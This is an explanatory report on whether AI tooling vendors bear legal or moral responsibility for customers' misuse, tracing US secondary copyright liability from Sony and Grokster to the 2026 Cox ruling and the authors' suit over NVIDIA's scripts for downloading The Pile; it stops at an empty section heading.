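# Are AI vendors responsible for what customers build with their tooling?

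## What AI vendors ship besides models, and what responsibility for its use can mean

Besides models, AI companies release code for downloading training data, settings for adapting a model to a new task, packages that developers build into their own programs, and services that adapt models on the company's own machines. This report calls all of these tooling. An upstream vendor is a company or project that makes and distributes a component others build on. A downstream customer is anyone who uses that component in a system of their own, whether or not they pay for it.

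Most customers do harmless things with tooling. Some build systems that copy protected works, deceive shoppers, track dissidents or leak private records, and the people harmed, or a government, may ask whether the vendor is partly responsible. Courts faced this question long before AI, in cases about video recorders, file-sharing programs and hacking tools. They repeatedly considered how much the vendor could still control after release and what it knew or intended.

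### The kinds of tooling and what the vendor still controls

A data loader is code that downloads or reads a dataset and prepares it for training. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* describes a general function that fetches any requested dataset from the company's public hub or the user's own disk and works out from the file extensions how to read it. Other loaders are short scripts for one particular dataset, and authors are suing the chipmaker NVIDIA over scripts of that sort. A vendor can take down or change a script it has published, but it has no technical way to stop people from running copies they already have. The dataset's host has a little more control, because removing the files breaks any script that fetches them from the host, but people who have already downloaded the data can still use it.

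The licence often makes the copying permanently lawful. The *Apache License 2.0* (2004), a common open-source licence reproduced by SPDX, gives every recipient "perpetual" and "irrevocable" permission to copy, change and redistribute the code. A vendor could write a licence that bans harmful uses, but the code would then fall outside the usual definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rules out any licence term that excludes particular people or fields of use. The Initiative explains the rule about fields as a way to keep licences from shutting out commercial users, but its wording also rules out bans on fake reviews or surveillance.

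A fine-tuning recipe is published code and settings for training an existing model further on new examples. The AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab publishes a collection of them, the *Tinker Cookbook*, which covers more than half a dozen common workflows, such as training a model to solve maths problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Recipes are as hard to withdraw as scripts. What they produce is also easy to share, because many recipes use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model untouched and stores the changes in a separate file. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives the size of such a file as tens of megabytes, about that of a short video clip.

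A software development kit, or SDK, is a package of code that developers include in their own programs. The vendor's choice of terms for an SDK matters, as SDKs for agents show. An agent is a program in which a model plans its own steps and calls other software to carry them out. OpenAI's Agents SDK is open source and supports more than 100 models besides OpenAI's own, so a customer who loses access to OpenAI models can run the same program on another company's model. Anthropic applies its commercial terms to its own Agent SDK, including when customers use it in products for their own customers. Anthropic can therefore enforce a contract, but only against violators it has found and is willing to pursue.

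With a hosted fine-tuning service, training runs on the vendor's computers. Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* supply the data and write the training logic, and the company runs the computation. The company can monitor and stop this work, and its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) reserve a right to monitor, "but not the obligation", and a right to suspend customers who break the rules. But customers can also download the trained weights, the numbers that make up the tuned model, and the company cannot shut off a downloaded copy. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a service that gives the vendor more control. Customers call the tuned model through OpenAI's interface, and OpenAI can block the model before anyone deploys it. OpenAI is winding that platform down and has closed it to new users.

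Downloadable weights can come with conditions too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads the weights it covers, so the company still has a legal claim against customers who break the policy, even though it can't switch off their copies.

An agent protocol is a shared set of rules by which agents connect to other programs. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced, is the best known. Anyone can write a program that follows a published protocol without asking the company behind it, but the company can control what it lists in its own directory. Anthropic reviews the third-party programs in its directory at the start and afterwards, and can require changes as a condition of staying listed. A program that Anthropic refuses to list can still run elsewhere.

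### An invented example: the review pipeline

Suppose a vendor publishes three things under an open-source licence: a script that downloads a large public collection of product reviews, a recipe for tuning an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) to write in a given style, and an agent SDK. The vendor's documentation illustrates the recipe with replies to customer complaints. A marketing firm downloads all three and combines them into a pipeline that runs with little human involvement. The pipeline writes five-star reviews of a client's kettles in the voices of invented shoppers and posts them on a shopping site.

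| Step | What the vendor chose | What the customer chose | Who could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch the data | Which dataset the script downloads by default | To keep only glowing reviews of kitchen goods | The vendor, before release; the dataset's host, until the customer had a copy; the customer |
| Tune the model | The method and default settings | The training examples, and the aim of passing for real shoppers | The customer; the service operator too, if the customer rents one |
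| Write the reviews | The SDK's features, and which safety checks are on by default | The instructions, the invented shoppers, the number of reviews | The customer; the model's host, if the customer uses a hosted model |
| Post them | To let agents connect to outside software | To open the accounts and post without human review | The customer; the shopping site |

The customer appears in every row and is the only party that chose to deceive anyone. The vendor made all its choices before this customer arrived, and each has an ordinary purpose. For example, a kettle maker could use the same script and recipe to sort complaints about leaking lids.

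A vendor that hosts the tuning service can test the models its customers make, but these tests can miss some kinds of misuse. After a tuning job, OpenAI tests the resulting model in 13 categories of harmful output and blocks it if too many answers fail. None of the categories explicitly covers fake reviews or fraud. The nearest, "illicit", covers advice on committing illicit acts, which a fake product review doesn't contain. A fake review can match a genuine one word for word, since what makes it fake is who posted it. A vendor that tests only the text will therefore probably miss it, but one that looks at usage patterns has a better chance, because it may see one account writing as thousands of different shoppers in a week.

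Vendors have rules against this kind of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans fake reviews and building tools for deceptive campaigns, and Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate the access of a customer it suspects of breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban deceit, fraud, scams and spam. Such policies bind people who use the company's services. In the example, the marketing firm tuned an open-weight model on its own machines and never opened an account with the vendor, so the vendor had no service to withdraw.

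### Four senses of responsibility

People who ask whether the vendor is responsible for the kettle reviews may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ.

One is liability for someone else's wrong, which lawyers call secondary liability. Here the marketing firm deceived people, and a rival kettle maker or a regulator argues that the vendor should pay as well because it helped, encouraged or controlled the firm. The names vary by field of law. Copyright law has contributory infringement (helping another person infringe) and vicarious liability (having control over the infringer and profiting directly from the infringement). Elsewhere the usual claim is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help. All of these require an underlying wrong, so if the reviews are lawful, the claims against both the firm and the vendor fail.

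A vendor can be liable for its own careless design even if its customer did nothing wrong. Suppose the SDK left its control port open to the internet by default, and a thief used it to steal the personal details of an honest customer's users. The case would depend on whether a reasonable vendor would have shipped that default and whether a safer one would have prevented the theft. That case is much easier to make against an unsafe default than against the review pipeline, where every component worked as designed.

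Regulation can impose a duty before anyone is harmed. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 25*, text as amended to July 2026), a company that supplies tools or components for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with that system's provider on what information, technical access and other help it will give. High-risk is a legal category for systems in sensitive settings, and a generator of kettle reviews would not obviously fall into it. Suppliers who release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they release a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89*, which gives the reasons for the exemption, says such developers should instead be encouraged to publish good documentation. The vendor in the example would therefore be exempt from this duty because of its licence, even if the customer had built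 something high-risk.

Moral blame is separate from all three. A vendor can break no law and still deserve criticism, for example for skipping an easy precaution against a widely expected misuse. Its defenders would answer that the marketing firm made a free and informed choice to lie, and that the same tools serve thousands of honest users whom any restriction would hurt. Both points carry weight, but the firm can be wholly to blame for lying while the vendor is to blame for a lesser fault. The disagreement is over how foreseeable the misuse was and how much the precaution would have burdened other users.

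Contracts only partly settle who is responsible. The Apache licence protects contributors from claims by the licence's user, and Thinking Machines Lab requires its customers to cover its losses from claims about their use of the service. These terms allocate losses between vendor and customer but don't bind third parties, so someone who bought a bad kettle because of invented reviews can still sue anyone the law allows.

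### Intending, knowing and having reason to know

Much of the law here turns on the vendor's state of mind, and three versions of the kettle story show the differences.

If a vendor advertises its kit as a quick way to fill a product page with fake five-star reviews, a court could find that it intended the deception. The vendor wants customers to use the kit that way, or at least tries to win customers by offering that use. Evidence of intention usually comes from the vendor's advertisements, tutorials and emails, and from features that make sense only for the wrongful use. Lawyers call it inducement when a vendor actively encourages the wrong.

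In another version the vendor advertises nothing of the sort, but the shopping site writes to tell it that a named customer is using its hosted service to post fake reviews, and attaches examples. The vendor reads the letter and keeps serving the account. It may not want the fake reviews, but it knows that a particular customer is posting them. This is much stronger than a general awareness that some users will misuse any popular tool. Whether general awareness is ever enough is one of the most contested points in the cases. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts also commonly treat a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it.

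In the last version, nobody writes to warn the vendor. The customer's support tickets ask how to make 400 accounts look unrelated, but no one at the vendor thinks about what that means. A court might find that the vendor had reason to know, or constructive knowledge, because a reasonable company with the same information would have realised what was happening. Ordinary contracts use a similar standard. Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers to upload data that they "know or reasonably should know" comes from young children, so a customer cannot avoid responsibility by never checking.

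The choice among these standards affects how vendors behave. If only actual knowledge counts, a vendor may be better off not looking at what its customers do. If reason to know is enough, a vendor with logs and support tickets runs more risk than one that published a script and had no further involvement, although the vendor with the logs is the one able to intervene. What a vendor knows also depends on how it checks on customers. According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, then relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. Registration gave the company a customer's stated purpose, while monitoring can reveal what the customer actually does, but only after it has started.

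### What a ruling on a motion to dismiss decides

In the United States, companies that are sued often file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case before either side has to produce evidence. The judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would add up to a legal wrong, without deciding whether they are true. A guide from Lewis & Clark Law School tells students to assume that all properly stated facts are true, even doubtful ones, "solely for purposes of ruling on the motion".

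When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge will accept for now a factual allegation such as "the vendor received a letter naming the account on 3 May and renewed the subscription on 4 May", but not a bare legal conclusion such as "the vendor aided and abetted fraud". The facts must also make the claim plausible. In *SQWIN SA v. Walmart Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas applied the Supreme Court's test from *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), which requires a plaintiff to show "more than a sheer possibility" that the defendant is liable, but not that liability is probable. Fraud claims face a stricter rule and must set out who said what, where and when, and why it was fraudulent. A vendor's state of mind is hard to plead at this stage because the emails that might show what it knew are usually still on its servers.

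A vendor whose motion to dismiss is denied can still win, because the case goes on to the exchange of documents and perhaps a trial, where the plaintiff has to prove what the judge merely assumed. A judge may grant the motion because the law recognises no such claim or because the complaint contains too few facts to support one, two grounds that the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's order in *Amobi v. Arizona Board of Regents et al* (2011) sets side by side. A ruling that the law recognises no such claim helps every company in the same position, at least in courts that follow it, but a ruling that the facts are too thin concerns only one complaint, which the judge will often let the plaintiff rewrite.

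## The video recorder, Grokster and Cox: when a toolmaker answers for copyright infringement

The US Copyright Act contains no express rule on when a company must pay for its customers' copying. Judges made the rules in disputes over films, video recorders and file-sharing programs, and the Supreme Court narrowed them in March 2026.

Much of the later argument already appeared in a 1911 Supreme Court case about a silent film. The Kalem Company had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film to distributors, as the copyright scholar Tyler Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Kalem objected that it had only sold the film, and that the theatres had shown it. The Court accepted that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans is not enough for liability, but ruled against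 Kalem because it had advertised the film for the infringing use.

In 1971 a federal appeals court stated a broader rule in *Gershwin*. Anyone who knows of infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is a contributory infringer. The court also said that vicarious liability, which rests on control and direct profit, does not require knowledge of the infringement. Other appeals courts adopted the rule on contributory infringement and used it until 2026. The words "materially contributes" put toolmakers at risk, since almost any useful tool contributes something to what people do with it.

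### Betamax and the staple article

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because buyers were taping the studios' programmes from television. Sony had no further dealings with buyers after the sale. An appeals court held Sony liable, but the Supreme Court reversed by 5 votes to 4 in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984). According to Ochoa, the justices had first voted 5 to 4 for the studios, but Sandra Day O'Connor changed her mind.

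Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed the test from patent law. Section 271(b) of the Patent Act of 1952 makes anyone who "actively induces" infringement liable. Section 271(c) separately covers anyone who sells a material part of a patented invention, knowing that it is specially made for infringing use. It exempts any "staple article" of commerce suitable for substantial non-infringing use, such as an ordinary bolt that also fits a patented machine. Without the exemption, the owner of a patent on the machine could control the trade in bolts.

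Stevens wanted the same limit on copyright, so that film studios could not control the market for recorders. Ochoa points out that Stevens worded the test three different ways in three consecutive sentences. A product "widely used" for legitimate purposes must already have many lawful users, but one "capable of" substantial lawful uses might have few. Later courts adopted "capable of", which favors toolmakers.

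The Betamax passed the Court's test. Representatives of the major sports leagues testified that they did not mind viewers recording games to watch later, and the children's television host Fred Rogers said the same of his programme. The Court also held that recording a broadcast to watch later was fair use even when the copyright owner objected. *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, by the digital-rights advocacy group EFF, credits the decision with protecting the makers of photocopiers, personal computers and the iPod from similar suits.

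### Grokster and the evidence of promotion

Napster, a music-sharing service, kept a central index of the files on its users' computers. It could therefore find and block infringing songs, and in 2001 an appeals court held that it was probably liable for failing to do so. Napster could not comply with the court's order and shut down. Grokster and StreamCast later distributed file-sharing software that worked without a central index. Like Sony, they had no control over their product once a customer had it, and an appeals court ruled for them because the software had lawful uses.

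The Supreme Court disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It explained that *Sony* bars courts from presuming unlawful intent merely because a company sells a product that some buyers misuse, but lets them consider other evidence of intent. A company that distributes a product to promote infringement, and shows this by "clear expression or other affirmative steps", is liable for the infringement that results.

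There was plenty of such evidence. Both companies had courted former Napster users, a group known to want free copyrighted music. Grokster had sent out a newsletter promoting its ability to provide particular popular works, and StreamCast had a program called OpenNap, a name that evoked Napster. Neither company had tried to develop filters, and both earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court cautioned that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself. Similarly, if an AI vendor ships a tool without a safeguard, the omission can support a case built on the vendor's advertisements or tutorials, but is not enough without such evidence.

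### Cox and the two ways to prove intent

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal file-sharing to internet addresses, and over about two years it sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices. Cox warned subscribers after a second notice, then cut off access until they responded, and after 13 notices considered ending their service. In that period it ended service for only 32 subscribers for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also had statements from Cox employees who preferred to protect subscription revenue.

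Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of identified infringement. That is consistent with 32 terminations, since subscribers who stop after a warning are not terminated. But the figure is Cox's own and doesn't cover copying that nobody detected.

A jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 each. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, upheld the finding of contributory infringement. It held that supplying a product knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe was enough. It rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid Cox a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox did not profit directly from the infringement.

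On 25 March 2026 the justices reversed the contributory finding in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). All nine agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion. Under that opinion, a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

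- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
- **Tailored to infringement:** the service is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" non-infringing uses.

A provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knows they are infringing and does too little to stop them. Cox had discouraged piracy, at least formally, and internet access has many lawful uses, so Cox could not be held liable for inducing infringement or for providing a service tailored to it.

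Thomas noted that the two routes match sections 271(b) and 271(c) of the patent statute. Guy Rub, in *The Cox Shock*, concludes that Thomas "essentially dismantled" the old test of knowledge plus material contribution. Eric Goldman (2026), in *Quick Comments on the SCOTUS Cox v. Sony Ruling*, welcomes the outcome but expects confusion over "tailored to infringement", which had never been the governing standard. Thomas took the idea from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*. Ochoa adds that Ginsburg spoke for only three justices, never used the word "tailored", and did not say these were the only two routes.

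### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other theories of liability available. She favored aiding and abetting, which the Court had recently applied outside copyright in cases about social media and gun makers. It requires intent to help a wrong succeed, but a court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. Her example was a person who doesn't want anyone to be shot but hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone.

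Cox could tell from a notice which connection had been used to infringe, but not who had used it. The infringer might have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections belonged to smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own. Sotomayor therefore thought it unreasonable to infer that Cox meant to help any particular person infringe.

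On precedent, she has the stronger argument. In *Grokster* the Court had explained that its *Sony* decision left room for other common-law rules that make people liable for their own fault, and Thomas did not deal with that passage. He reasoned that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly, so he was reluctant to go beyond the forms the Court had already recognised. He could also cite a long line of statements that knowledge alone is not enough for liability, but those mostly concerned sellers of goods, who lose contact with the buyer. Thomas treated service providers the same way. Ochoa argues that they are different because they deal with their customers continuously and may learn that a specific one intends to infringe.

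Sotomayor also argued that the ruling leaves internet providers little reason to qualify for the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act protects service providers from copyright liability if they meet certain conditions, including reasonably implementing a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox had lost this protection in earlier litigation because its policy was too weak. Under the ruling, she argued, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a website that hosted only pirated works, or to a customer whose previous provider had cut him off for years of piracy, and face no liability. Cox's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the safe harbour would do nothing under such a rule.

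Thomas replied that Congress had created defences, not liability, and had specified that a provider's failure to qualify must not count against its other defences. He is correct, but his reply doesn't explain what the safe harbour is still for. Sotomayor's own account, in which Congress legislated while the limits of secondary liability were unclear, points to a better answer. Congress may have been protecting providers against a liability that courts would later reject. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, an article in the George Washington Law Review, makes a similar suggestion about the safe harbour for search engines. Paul Goldstein (2026) sides with Sotomayor in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*.

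Her charge that the majority made the safe harbour obsolete fits companies that only provide internet access, but it fits hosts, which store users' files, much less well. Ochoa expects hosts to keep honouring takedown notices, because the safe harbour also protects them from direct and vicarious liability, neither of which requires an intent to infringe.

For an AI vendor, the disagreement matters most when the vendor knows who the customer is. Suppose a publisher writes to a hosted fine-tuning service, naming an account that is training a model to reproduce the publisher's novels, and the service's logs confirm it. Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would be much weaker in that case, and a jury might infer an intent to help. Under the majority's rule, the vendor is not a contributory infringer unless it encouraged the copying or its service has little use besides infringement.

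### How lower courts have used Cox

Six days after the *Cox* ruling, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong, a federal judge in California, refused Twitter's request for judgment on the pleadings in *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*. Such a request, like a motion to dismiss, is decided on the plaintiff's version of the facts. The plaintiff, a photographer's company, alleged that it had sent takedown requests for 111 works and that Twitter had ignored them. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Twitter had received details of specific infringing works and taken no action, and Grecco alleged that Twitter's conduct was wilful.

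This is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. Frimpong found no inducement, because failing to remove a photograph does not show an aim to promote infringement, and Twitter plainly has lawful uses. That rules out both routes to liability that Thomas allowed. In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, Goldman (2026) suspects that Frimpong had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled, and could imagine an appeals court reversing all of it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reads the case as separating a company with some compliance programme from one that did nothing. Thomas did mention Cox's warnings as evidence against inducement, but he did not make them a condition of escaping liability.

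Frimpong also let two claims proceed that *Cox* does not address. She held that leaving the photographs up after notice could make Twitter a direct infringer. She allowed the vicarious liability claim because Twitter could have removed the images and allegedly earned revenue from the traffic they drew.

Other early rulings are less informative. Judge Vince Chhabria let a contributory infringement claim against Meta continue without citing *Cox*, according to *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright suits. The Supreme Court set aside a judgment against Grande Communications, another internet provider, and told the appeals court to reconsider. In late July Grande was still asking that court to rule in its favour, according to its *Letter Brief regarding Impact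 of Supreme Court's Decision in Cox Communications* (2026).

The clearest further guidance came in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Hikma v. Amarin*, a patent case about a generic drug. The justices held unanimously that inducement requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement. The encouragement can be implicit, as with the name OpenNap, but a vague statement that somebody could read as an invitation to infringe is not enough. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) says the holding will matter in copyright cases too. If it does, a slogan like "create anything you can imagine" would probably be too vague to make an AI company liable, while a tutorial on generating a studio's superhero could well be enough.

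### Claims over what AI users generate

The suits against OpenAI show how much *Cox* changed. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let news publishers pursue contributory claims over infringing text that ChatGPT users had generated. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that the New York Times had supplied hundreds of pages of examples and that the publishers alleged such infringement was widely publicised. These allegations mainly concerned what OpenAI knew.

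After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on those claims and the publishers gave them up. Stein then permanently dismissed their "material contribution" claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause to amend their complaints. Since the publishers had agreed to the dismissal, he did not need to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. Stein dismissed another publisher's claims, Ziff Davis's, about several newer OpenAI models without prejudice, so Ziff Davis may still bring them back. In July, publishers suing the AI company Cohere dropped their contributory claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues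 to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026).

Film studios have done better against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) describes allegations that the company marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' superheroes both in its own advertisements and in promotions it paid Instagram users to post. Offit Kurman, another law firm, adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making scenes such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case, finding that the targeted advertising was enough to plead inducement. The studios had also sent MiniMax a letter demanding that it stop, but under *Cox* the letter alone would not have saved their contributory claim.

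A similar suit against the image generator Midjourney may be a closer case. Midjourney argues that no evidence shows it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal answer that *Cox* leaves room for claims of intentionally promoting infringement. Midjourney was still pressing its motion in late August. In its reply, it argues that the studios rely partly on the conduct of third parties, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

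### A vendor that knows about misuse

After *Cox*, a vendor of a general-purpose tool faces much less legal risk from knowing that some customers use the tool to infringe copyright. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) draws the same conclusion for AI developers that do not market, design or otherwise steer their tools towards infringement. A vendor can therefore read its logs and support tickets with less fear that what it learns will make it a contributory infringer, but it also has less legal reason to act on what it finds.

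What the vendor's staff say to customers matters more. A support engineer who reads a request for help copying a film character and does nothing has probably not induced infringement. But an engineer who explains how to get past the filter has taken a specific step to encourage the copying, and the company may be liable.

Vendors that host their tools still risk vicarious liability, since most courts treat the power to terminate a customer's access as sufficient control. Whether a vendor profits directly from infringement is harder to settle. A service that charges for each image earns money on every infringing one, which looks more direct than Cox's flat fee. However, the Fourth Circuit required evidence that the chance to infringe had attracted customers or led them to pay more, and proof that heavy infringers bought larger data packages was not enough. A vendor that gives away a script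 faces little risk of vicarious liability, because it earns nothing from the script's use and cannot cut anyone off.

Trademark law may also be stricter than copyright. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants to argue that *Cox* undermines that rule. Until a court agrees, a vendor warned that a customer is generating counterfeit logos is at greater legal risk than one warned that a customer is generating pirated novels.

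Courts have also not settled how much of a product to examine when deciding whether it is tailored to infringement. Sony sold one machine and Cox one service, but AI toolkits contain many separate parts. A judge has already let authors proceed against NVIDIA by considering a few scripts separately from the toolkit that included them.

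## NVIDIA's scripts for downloading The Pile

NVIDIA makes the chips on which companies train most large AI models, and it also supplies training software. One package, the NeMo Megatron Framework, came with scripts that download The Pile, a public collection of text, and prepare it for training. The Pile contained about 197,000 pirated books.

The novelist Abdi Nazemian and other authors sued NVIDIA in March 2024 for using their books to train its own models. In January 2026, Judge Jon Tigar let them add claims that NVIDIA is also liable for copying by its customers, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bad news for NVIDIA* (2026). The authors say NVIDIA gave corporate customers software built to download The Pile, including the pirated books.

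### The Pile and Books3

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published The Pile at the end of 2020 so that people outside the large companies could train language models. It holds about 886 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 sources. Web pages make up the largest part, and the rest includes medical papers, program code, US court opinions, patents, Wikipedia, film subtitles and out-of-copyright books.

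Books3, another of the 22 parts, is about 108 gigabytes, or roughly an eighth of The Pile, and the authors say it contains about 196,640 books, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*. The books came from Bibliotik, a private website whose members swapped pirated e-books. The paper that introduced The Pile names Bibliotik as the source, so a company that read it had good reason to suspect the books were unlicensed.

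EleutherAI mixed The Pile's 22 parts together before splitting the collection into 30 compressed files. Each document is labeled with the part it came from, but the books are scattered through all the files, about 6,500 per file if spread evenly. Someone who wants only the court opinions has to download books too and delete them afterwards.

In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for authors and publishers, persuaded the website hosting Books3 to remove it. Copies survive elsewhere.

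### What the scripts do

A settings file tells the script where The Pile is hosted, which of the 30 files to fetch, and whether to prepare them for training. The work then runs in this order:

1. The script downloads the chosen files from the host, which is not NVIDIA. On a cluster of computers it gives different files to different machines, so that the downloads run side by side.
2. It decompresses each file into plain text, with one document to a line.
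3. It fetches a vocabulary, a list of words and word fragments in which each entry has a number.
4. It replaces the text of every document with the matching numbers, because models train on numbers.
5. It writes the numbers into files that NVIDIA's training program can read, with an index showing where each document begins.

A customer who runs all five steps makes at least three copies of every book, one compressed, one in plain text, and one as numbers. The customer can set the scripts to delete the first two along the way. Anyone with the vocabulary can turn the third back into the original text. The fourth step removes the labels, so a customer who wants to leave the books out has to do so after downloading them and before that step.

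Only the first step is specific to The Pile. The other four would work just as well on a customer's own documents, and much of the legal dispute is about whether a court should consider the first step by itself.

### The authors' claim and NVIDIA's answer

*Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), filed nine days after the Supreme Court ruled, argues that NVIDIA is liable on both grounds for liability that survived *Cox*, inducement and supplying something tailored to infringement.

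To support their inducement claim, the plaintiffs allege that NVIDIA worried its customers would find downloading The Pile too slow, so it wrote and distributed code that could download and extract all 30 files in about 70 minutes. Speed alone is weak evidence of inducement, since a faster internet connection also speeds up infringement. The allegation is stronger because the code sped up the copying of one named dataset that NVIDIA allegedly knew contained pirated works.

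The authors argue that the scripts are tailored to infringement because a customer could not use them without downloading the authors' books. They add that *Cox* would have come out differently if the internet provider had also given subscribers a program that automatically downloaded pirated films.

NVIDIA (2026) filed its own brief the same day. It first argues that the download was an optional configuration, since a customer had to modify the script before it would download anything and could use it with any dataset, including the customer's own. NVIDIA also says the framework has many lawful uses, such as training on licensed or public-domain text, recognizing speech and analyzing biological molecules. The authors' own complaint describes the framework as a way for customers to build their own models.

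NVIDIA also argues that it never promoted the framework as a tool for infringement. It reads *Cox* to mean that inducement depends on what a company said and did to encourage users, not on the tool's design, even if the company built the tool to make infringement possible. NVIDIA adds that the authors do not allege that any customer downloaded The Pile with an NVIDIA tool. It contends that this leaves only a claim that it knew what its software could do and failed to disable one feature, and that *Cox* ruled out liability on that basis.

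NVIDIA compared its framework to Microsoft Word and Adobe Acrobat, which open pirated documents as readily as lawful ones. The authors replied that the comparison would fit better if Word had a function for downloading pirated books straight into the page. Their version is closer to the script they describe, while NVIDIA's is closer to steps two to five, where the software processes whatever text it receives.

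The two sides also disagree about what the script does. The authors say that running it downloads The Pile automatically, while NVIDIA says it downloads nothing until a customer changes it. Both could be partly right if the script came with The Pile's details filled in and the download switched off. The code in the versions NVIDIA gave to customers should settle this.

### Judge Tigar's ruling

Miller (2026), in *Nvidia bid to dismiss authors' copyright claims faces skeptical US judge*, reported that at the April hearing Judge Tigar doubted NVIDIA's arguments on direct and contributory infringement but was inclined to dismiss the vicarious infringement claim. Tigar ruled that way on 5 May 2026.

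Tigar first found that the authors had adequately alleged knowledge. According to Loeb & Loeb, he reasoned that NVIDIA had itself trained several models on The Pile and then given customers scripts for obtaining the dataset, which went beyond a general awareness of what its products could do. TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA Denies Copyright Infringement Claims in Authors' AI Lawsuit* (2024) reported that NVIDIA had admitted that year to training on The Pile but denied making multiple copies of Books3.

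Tigar then let the claim go ahead on both routes. For inducement, he found it enough that NVIDIA allegedly developed and distributed code to download and extract the copyrighted files. NVIDIA had argued that the authors needed to allege advertising or promotion, but Tigar treated advertising as one example of an inducing act, not a requirement. For tailoring, he agreed with the authors that the question was about the specific scripts. The scripts allegedly "have no other purpose" than to speed up infringement, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit*.

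The reasoning on inducement is the weaker of the two. *Grokster* treats instructions for an infringing use as evidence of intent, and a script that fetches The Pile with a single command works much like a set of instructions. But if writing and releasing the code counts as encouragement, the same fact proves both routes to liability, which the Supreme Court treated as separate. In *Hikma*, decided the following month, the Court also required encouragement to be clear and affirmative. The authors would have a stronger argument if the 70-minute figure came from a manual or sales document that customers read, because NVIDIA would then have been telling customers how quickly they could get The Pile.

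Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim but let the authors try again. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it had a legal right or a practical ability to stop customers from obtaining or using the books. They also gave no facts showing that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

The authors' claim that NVIDIA itself infringed also survived. NVIDIA had argued that one model, Megatron 345M, was trained only on parts of The Pile other than Books3, and asked Tigar to accept information from its website to support this. He refused because a document's presence on a public website does not establish that its contents are true.

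All of this rests on the complaint's allegations. As Frankfurt Kurnit points out, the plaintiffs still have to establish that NVIDIA designed the scripts with infringement in mind and that The Pile contained their works.

### How much of the software to examine

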